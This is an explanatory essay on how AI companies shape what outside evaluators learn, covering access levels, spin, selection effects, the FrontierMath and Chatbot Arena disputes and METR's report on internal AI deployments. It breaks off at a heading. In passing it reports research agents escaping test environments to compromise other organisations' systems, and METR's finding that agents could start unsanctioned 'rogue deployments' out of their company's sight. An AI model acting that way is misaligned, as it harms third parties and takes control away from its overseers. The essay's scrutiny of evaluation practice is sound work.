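# How AI developers control what outside evaluators and journalists learn

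## What AI companies know, and how they can control what outsiders learn

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also invite some external evaluators, who are people or organisations outside a company that test its models or examine its safety practices. Examples include METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Regulators, customers and the public cannot inspect an unreleased model themselves, so they depend on what evaluators and journalists can find out.

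The company controls most of the conditions under which outsiders study it. It grants them access to models, documents, data, staff and time. It agrees with them on the scope of the work, meaning the questions, dates and systems it may cover. Often it also has some editorial control, the power to approve, change or block what they publish. A company can use these powers to bury an unwelcome finding or just to protect its trade secrets, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it is doing.

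### What a company knows about an unreleased model

In the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz writes that results from tests of unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies that run them. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits them for reporting it, and adds that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened.

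*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives a fuller list. The company has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and knows its architecture, training methods, data, procedure for generating answers and safeguard design. It also has versions without safety training, which answer requests that the public product would refuse. Evaluators want those versions because a refusal hides what the model can do.

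Missing information about any one of these can spoil a test. Bucknall and colleagues recall that researchers once showed GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. A public web page collects TikZ drawings of animals, and the training data may have included it. An evaluator who cannot search that data cannot tell whether the model worked out how to draw the unicorn or reproduced a drawing it had memorized. A more basic problem is that evaluators may not know which version of a model they are testing. A company could in principle give evaluators a cautious model and customers a more useful one, and evaluators without a reliable version identifier would not know.

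### Kinds of access

The simplest form of access is sending queries and reading the answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks deeper forms by how much of the model's internals an evaluator can reach. These include activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input, and gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Some evaluators may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

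| Access to the model | What the evaluator can do | What it makes possible | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | No warning before release; safeguards and usage limits obscure the model's full ability | Lowest |
| Black-box | Send queries and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts) | Finds many dangerous abilities, but no sample of queries covers every possible input | Low |
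| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on custom data | Gives more precise estimates and draws out hidden behaviour | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and architecture |
| White-box | See all activations and gradients, and choose how fine-tuning alters the model | Can expose abilities that queries miss entirely | Reverse engineering, in the extreme of the weights themselves |

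Access to a company's documents is separate from access to its model. A company can, for example, give only a yes-or-no assurance about its internal test results, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but it is still the company's word about evidence the evaluator has not seen.

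Developers can also limit what evaluators learn by giving them little time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less can catch obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

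Outsiders with access to staff can ask why the company made a decision and which tests it dropped. Embedded evaluators, who are external but work inside the company with access to some internal systems and staff, have the most access of this kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a range with a few well-resourced embedded evaluators at one end and a large number of auditors with more independence but less access at the other.

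Goyal and colleagues also tested whether deeper access improves an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how deep its access to the audited model went. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. For detecting lies by language models, opening a first hidden layer to the auditor was crucial, but opening more was not. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

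A company that withholds its model's internals does not necessarily cripple the evaluation, because it may be able to offer more queries instead. Internals mattered most, however, when the auditor had reason to distrust the company. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,500 small classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones of the day.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they send the questions through the company's own servers, the company can record them, and a model later trained on them will score well because it has already seen them. There is at least one technical remedy. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, Google DeepMind staff wrote, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

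### Withholding, spin and punishment

Withholding means keeping relevant information from an outsider, or from the outsider's readers. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. The public knew about this behaviour because users had seen it, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

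Spin is selectively presenting or timing true information to leave a favourable impression. For example, a company might report how a model performs on a weapons test with its safeguards switched on, but omit the result without them. The reported result is accurate but understates what someone who defeats the safeguards could get from the model. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a known reporting problem. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. This figure is suggestive at most, because the filers were companies in general rather than AI developers, and some no doubt had good news to report.

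Punishment means harming someone in response to an unwelcome finding or disclosure, for example by cutting off their access, dismissing them or taking legal action. A company punishes an evaluator if it reacts to a damaging report by leaving that evaluator out of the next round of testing. The motive is hard to prove, because companies change contractors for many reasons. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers there and at three other universities searched news articles for the methods AI companies use to influence policy, and found 27 patterns of what they call corporate capture. The University Network's *Big AI Uses Big Tobacco Tactics to Shape Regulation* lists retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers among those methods. Because the study relied on news coverage, it can show that journalists reported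 retaliation but not how common retaliation is.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers deliberately disclose most of what outsiders learn about their practices. Employees are the main source of other information, but the law protects them unevenly. US whistleblower protections are generally weaker in private firms than in the public sector. Employees may also lack protection if they report that their company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, because the breach may not be illegal.

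Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, sort the ways a firm can obstruct knowledge of its risks into four practices, drawing on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals:

- information generation: influencing what research people conduct, and how;
- information visibility: controlling what the firm shares internally and externally;
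- perceived information credibility: shaping how others interpret risk evidence and whether they trust it;
- information acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting recognition of the risks.

Withholding information affects its visibility, and most spin affects its credibility. Outsiders most easily overlook control over information generation, because a test that nobody ran leaves no document to leak. A short deadline or a narrow scope can prevent tests from being run, whether or not the company intended it. To address this problem, Ezell and Bucknall propose compulsory experiments and risk assessments done outside the firm. They also propose limits on confidentiality and protection for people who report risks.

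### Why companies hold back

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason for companies to limit what outsiders learn. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, including better architectures, halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned a model's design could save much of the effort of developing it. Even modest access can reveal part of the design, since an evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's dimensions.

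Security is another reason to limit what outsiders can access and learn. Someone who knows how a safeguard works can defeat it more easily, and an evaluator given a model without safeguards could misuse it or lose control of it. Some findings are themselves dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that results showing a new offensive technology could spur others to invest in it, and cites the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

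Companies also have a fair reason to ask for corrections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites internal teams' deep knowledge of their own systems. An engineer may quickly see that an evaluator misconfigured a tool or tested an outdated version. Checking a draft for such mistakes protects both the public and the company, but the review becomes a problem when the reviewer can also change the conclusions.

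Other motives for secrecy are harder to defend in public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists reputational damage and regulatory enforcement, along with leaks and lost trade secrets, among the things that discourage companies from reporting test results to government. Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy about training data can help a company defend itself against copyright claims. At a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a risk before it had a fix. The summary concludes that without some protection, people may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone else.

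A confidentiality clause that protects a recipe for a pathogen will also cover an evaluation score the company wants to hide out of embarrassment, unless the clause is narrowly worded.

Most of the legitimate reasons for withholding information call for handling it carefully, and few justify sharing none of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest secure document rooms, temporary accounts and remote interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets maximum transparency as the default. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should state their aims and methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as weapons-related datasets or techniques for defeating safeguards. If a company insists on removing a passage before publication, the evaluator can still issue a redaction statement, a public note on whether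 the missing material mattered to its conclusions.

### Why companies disclose

AI companies that test their own models have a credibility problem, which they usually address through outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments can build confidence in safety claims. OpenAI describes its outside testers as a protection against self-confirmation. This assurance is partly for customers and governments. Developers often pay for assessments that no law requires, which they would be unlikely to do if openness brought them no benefit.

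*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most publicly acknowledge none. The few that disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet the norm. AI developers make firmer commitments, but these vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that three developers promise ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments, while most only list the risks they consider.

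MINT describes access for auditors as becoming a legal obligation and cites SB 315, which Illinois has enacted. Its backers include AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AVERI holds that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. California's narrower SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the law ties to death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger this requirement. Models that a company uses only in-house are another gap. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

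### Pressure without a threat

An evaluator who depends on a company for future work can feel pressure even if nobody at the company applies any. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Let each engagement be worth 1 to the evaluator, and let the company normally renew with probability 0.9. The value of the whole relationship, V, is the present engagement plus a 0.9 chance of being in the same position again:

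V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10.

Suppose that a harsh report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 0.6, after which the chance would return to normal. The relationship is then worth 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 engagements instead of 10, so the report costs the evaluator three times what it earns from the current job.

An evaluator can feel this pressure just from expecting the company to be less welcoming, even if the company makes no threat and does not intend to retaliate. The pressure is greatest when renewal is normally most likely. If the normal chance of renewal were 0.5, the relationship would be worth only 2 engagements, and the same drop of 0.3 would lose the evaluator 0.6 of an engagement.

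Concern for its reputation can discourage an evaluator from going easy on a client. Suppose an evaluator has five such clients, worth 50 in all, and would lose them all if someone exposed a whitewash. A 6 per cent chance of exposure would then cancel the gain of 3 from going easy. This only works if someone has enough access to expose the whitewash. Public commitments may also help. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, has published reports on unreleased models independently of the developers and has adopted a shared standard for evaluators, AEF-1. It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluator, and researchers tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

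### Results that never appear

Honest evaluators can leave readers with a false picture even when every published report is accurate. Suppose ten companies commission evaluations and four get bad results. Two of those four end the engagement before anything is published, and no outsider learns that it took place. Readers see eight reports, two of them bad, and conclude that a quarter of companies have a problem, when the true share is four in ten.

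This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases that become public differ from those that do not. It can also happen within a single company, if staff run ten tests on a model and publish only the eight most flattering results. Selection can also make companies look worse than they are. Quiet cooperation between companies and their critics seldom makes the news, so someone who learned about the industry only from public disputes would probably overestimate how often companies retaliate.

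A reader who knew that ten evaluations had begun would be much harder to mislead. If only eight reports were published, two of them with bad results, the reader would know that the total number of bad results was between two and four, and could ask why two reports were missing.

### When silence gives a company away

Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, withholding bad news does not work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he announces "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that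 the box is empty. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he has said, so he does best to state the true number.

Economists call this result unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality, which makes silence look worse, so the seller with the next best product discloses too, and so on. According to *False Modesty*, even a seller with mediocre or bad news must disclose it to avoid seeming to have worse news.

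Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the point for a salesman who holds several pieces of evidence about a product's quality. Write x for the evidence, θ for the quality and r(x) for what the salesman chooses to report. He could always reveal everything, so he will pick a different report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

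But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same mean. Since one side is never below the other, they must be equal in practically every case. The salesman has therefore hidden nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Milgrom states that this requires the buyer to be able to check the salesman's statements, including the statement that he has reported everything he knows. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence, say five results out of forty. The salesman then reports the five most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of the five. Busy readers of a long safety report are in that position, except that they often do not know whether the company ran forty tests or five.

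The argument weakens quickly if companies can have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose that five of ten companies have never run a certain safety test, and the other five have scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, with high scores better. Readers cannot tell which companies ran the test, and they expect an untested company to score 50, the average. If the companies with 10 and 30 stay silent, readers see seven silent companies and expect them to score about 41 on average. Both low scorers therefore gain from silence, while the company with 50 does better to publish, so unraveling stops with two of the five tested companies still silent.

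*Unmitigated?* describes a similar problem among large companies today. So few of them report how they manage AI risks that outsiders cannot tell which of the silent companies manage those risks well and which do not manage them. AI developers also have innocent reasons for silence, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding dangerous details, and a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons.

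Silence therefore protects a company mainly when readers do not notice it or cannot interpret it, so the exact terms of an evaluation matter. Readers can see that a paragraph has been blacked out, but not that a sentence has been softened at the company's request. If a confidentiality agreement, a contract that bars its signatory from disclosing specified information, covers only the test results, readers can still ask why an evaluation they knew about produced no report. They have no reason to ask if the agreement also covers the evaluation's existence.

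## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: undisclosed terms behind public scores

An accurate test score can still mislead readers who do not know who owns the questions or how many attempts went unpublished. In 2025, readers learned they had lacked such facts about two widely quoted tests of AI models, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena.

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, made up of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, collected from mathematicians. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems secret. The news site Ars Technica reported that the secrecy stopped AI companies from training on the problems.

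On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had scored over 25 per cent on FrontierMath. A few hours earlier, Epoch had added a sentence to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the new sentence. The post also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the questions and answers.

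Epoch AI confirmed OpenAI's funding and access in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

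The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only around the time of the o3 launch. Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a reply to the LessWrong post that the contract had also barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch's formal statement does not mention this restriction. In it, Epoch acknowledges that it failed to explain OpenAI's access and ownership in December, when it was already free to name the company.

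The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch told only those who asked, as its director Jaime Sevilla acknowledged in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to discuss the problems by email. Many did not know that a leading AI company owned the problems.

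OpenAI's confidentiality clause explains why its name was missing, but not why so many contributors were unaware that any company was involved. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. Epoch gave no reason for the clause in its statement. OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason, such as not wanting to reveal its work before a launch.

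### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This broader denial matters because a developer can gradually fit a model to a test without training on it, by running each experimental version through the same questions and keeping whichever scores best.

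Epoch could have checked OpenAI's score with a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Besiroglu wrote as if one already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed the score was genuine. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he also said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

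The public version of o3 scored 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to *Nobody's Perfect*. The gap between this result and OpenAI's higher score does not show that OpenAI's claim was false. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the higher score came from "aggressive" computing settings. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have given the model better tools, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290.

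A later test of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro offers better evidence on whether access helped. It used Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems, two of which were public. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch held back the remaining 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that five of them were held-out problems. The model therefore solved 25 per cent of the held-out problems, compared with about 11 per cent of those OpenAI had. Eight solved problems are too few to settle the question, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had exploited its access.

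None of this evidence shows that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December 2024 had good reason to feel misled, because they thought OpenAI's score came from an independent test, when OpenAI owned the questions.

### Chatbot Arena's unpublished attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types in a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport, in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores. On the site's scale,

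P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 per cent of its contests.

Companies could also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how companies used this option in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combining records of about two million contests that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The site's public data left out the private tests, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them.

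The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. They attributed 10 to Google over three months and none to academic labs. Variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are estimates, because a model can misidentify its maker. The researchers also note that their collection period coincided with Meta's launch, so they may have undercounted variants from companies that launched models at other times.

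The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 model variants and then made one public, which ranked second. The public did not see scores for the others.

Meta's public entry caused a separate dispute because Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). They added the openly downloadable version of the model to the site so that voters could judge it too.

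Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed voters one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each measured score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low. The company publishes only the higher result.

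There are four equally likely outcomes: both copies score high, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The company can publish 1220 in three of them and must settle for 1180 in one. Its published score is on average

(3 × 1220 + 1180) / 4 = 1210.

The model appears 10 points better than it is, although every vote was honest. With five copies, the average published score rises to almost 1219. If chance errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is more realistic, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

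Singh and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but it reports their size inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of roughly 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives roughly 50 points from testing twenty.

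### The operators' rebuttal

The operators, now called Arena, published a point-by-point reply, which is most persuasive on the size of the effect. The simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and Arena objects that this assumption was arbitrary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would let a model win just under 52 per cent of contests against an equally good one. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so with a third as many votes the gain would be about 19 points.

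The two estimates also measure different things. The simulated variants differ in quality as well as luck, so part of the 50 or 100 points comes from finding a better model. Arena sees this as a benefit of private testing, and The Decoder quotes its operators calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit people's preferences. Singh and colleagues accept that private tests have valid reasons, but object that a company that enters many variants can outrank one that enters a single model, even if the second company's models are better on average.

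Arena's answer on the identical copies is weaker. Arena points out that the copies' confidence intervals (the ranges in which their true scores probably lie) overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. That is correct, but the researchers argue that a company can benefit from chance by publishing only the higher score.

Arena adds that the bias fades as new users vote. If the site pooled 2,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, the expected error would halve. Readers on launch day would still have seen the inflated score.

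Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that in early 2025 it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge that Arena refused smaller companies. Arena also says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" in a future policy that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only in discussions with the operators.

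Private tests also give a company data. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena rightly objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not measure the effect on human votes. The researchers counter that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's.

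Arena's reply does not refute the main complaint. Arena confirms that it publishes results only for publicly available models, so a company could test many versions, release one and keep the other scores private.

### What readers can find out in 2026

In June 2025 Epoch promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders of each benchmark when releasing it. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results.

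Readers can now find the terms beside the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice next to its chart.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems, so the older scores are a poor guide to what models could do. Outside mathematicians could not read most of the problems, so they had little chance of finding the errors. Epoch's *Funders* page lists a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data among its contracts with OpenAI.

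The same page lists a contract with Google DeepMind to test a mathematics system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself, and that the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. The paper adds that Google placed no limit on computation, unlike in most FrontierMath tests. Readers of this score know who commissioned the test and what the developer could see.

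Epoch alone owns its newer benchmark, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions, and on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page it promises all buyers the same access. By the launch in July 2026, only OpenAI had bought access, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI still had access that its rivals lacked, but they could now buy it too.

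Arena has changed less. In its April 2026 rules, it discloses that every provider may test multiple variants before release. Arena marks any score that draws on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It had first proposed doing this only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A provider that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena (2026) also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had largely disappeared from voting while the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

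Arena did not adopt the researchers' most important recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena reports the results of completed private tests only to the company. The rules do not require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried, so although readers can see that a new model's score is preliminary, they cannot tell whether it was the company's only attempt or the best of thirty. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its public data, but it releases only a fraction of its data, and Singh and colleagues found that the releases they studied omitted private contests.

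## METR's Frontier Risk Report: testing inside four companies on negotiated terms

METR publishes many of the terms on which it works with AI companies, so outsiders can examine them more closely than most. In May 2026 it released a report on the risks from AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in-house. The four companies gave METR deeper access than before, and METR let any company leave the project without the public finding out.

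### Free models but no fees

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate non-profit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR says the same of all its risk assessments on its *Featured Research* page.

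METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. Barnes says several companies provide free access for METR's research even when it is not evaluating anything for them.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. It can afford to, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donors can't give it access to unreleased models, and a company could still punish it by withholding one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

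### Testing before release, 2023 to 2025

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, not the audits some people took it for. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access a proper evaluation would have needed. There was also no formal agreement that its findings would affect release decisions.

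METR appears to have had no further special access by the time outside observers reviewed developers' arrangements in 2024. Google did give several outside groups an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks that year. They could turn off its safety filters, but otherwise they could only send it queries and read its answers. Google paid them for their time.

The companies said that early testing was harder than it looked. Anthropic reported that it had to provide significant science and engineering support to work with METR, and its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic's staff had to keep a model running for METR while they rebuilt the systems that served the company's models. This helps explain why the first collaboration was difficult, but it explains less well why companies gave so little access afterwards.

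Access improved in 2025, at least for METR. When it evaluated GPT-5 before release, OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" of assumptions about the model that METR wanted the company to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. Other evaluators still had little time, including those who had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and reached its usage limits before they could finish a large test.

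Barnes raised a different objection to testing just before release in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. By then the company has already built the model, its staff may be using it, and someone could have stolen it. Delaying the release could even do harm, because outside experts can only raise the alarm about a model they can use. Barnes wanted companies to assess the risks before training a new model, and outsiders to know roughly what the companies already had in-house.

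METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) laid out a plan based on this idea. METR would assess each company periodically, whether or not the company was about to release anything, and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The Frontier Risk Report was the first attempt to carry out this plan.

### How METR produced the report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that made them. METR uses this term for a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report covers 16 February to 16 March.

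METR first signed a pilot agreement with each company. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. The pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, which made METR more independent.

Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the company's AI work was advancing. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that companies described their models' architecture and their monitoring systems, reported incidents privately, and stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the findings of a METR researcher who had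 worked inside Anthropic.

METR could check some of this information against the models it was testing, but for training methods it relied much more on what each company told it.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public version, and could have details removed or made anonymous. Until a company approved the use of any of this information, it could leave the project for any reason, and METR would not tell readers that it had taken part.

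One week before it planned to publish, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report, which it described as a notice, not a request for approval. After the companies commented, METR made minor corrections and added some information. It published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a company's efforts to stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months, so the nine weeks mattered. A company could have delayed bad news through a slow approval process, even without a veto. METR does not accuse any company of this, and it attributes much of the effort to the lack of an established template.

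### What METR left out

METR opened the report by stating that, apart from cuts noted in the text, none of the removed information was important to its conclusions. It explained in a footnote that it noted a cut only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note these cuts individually.

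The statement is therefore narrower than it may sound. Suppose one company monitored only a tenth of its agents' work and asked METR to remove the figure. If METR had enough evidence from other companies to conclude that monitoring was patchy, removing the figure would not have affected that conclusion, but the company's customers and regulators would have wanted to know the figure.

METR also admitted that it had set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest. Because the bar for mentioning cuts was also high, a fairly important passage could be removed without METR objecting or telling readers.

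METR said it chose not to make some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, so those claims never went to the companies for approval. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

METR explained that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It still stood by its conclusions.

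An editor might cut weak and marginal claims from any report, but doing so would tilt this one in the companies' favour if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships with the companies, which suggests that it was at least somewhat stricter.

Avoiding comparisons probably hurts readers more. A company with good safeguards gains little from a report that does not set it apart from its rivals, and a company with poor ones has less reason to improve. METR may have had to accept this to get four competitors into the same project, because a company that expected to come last in a public ranking would have had good reason to refuse.

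METR deserves credit for disclosing all of this, since readers could not have discovered it from the report's findings. It was less forthcoming in its June 2026 progress report for supporters. There METR called the access "unprecedented" and the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, but did not mention the silent exit or the bar for contesting redactions.

### What a silent exit hides

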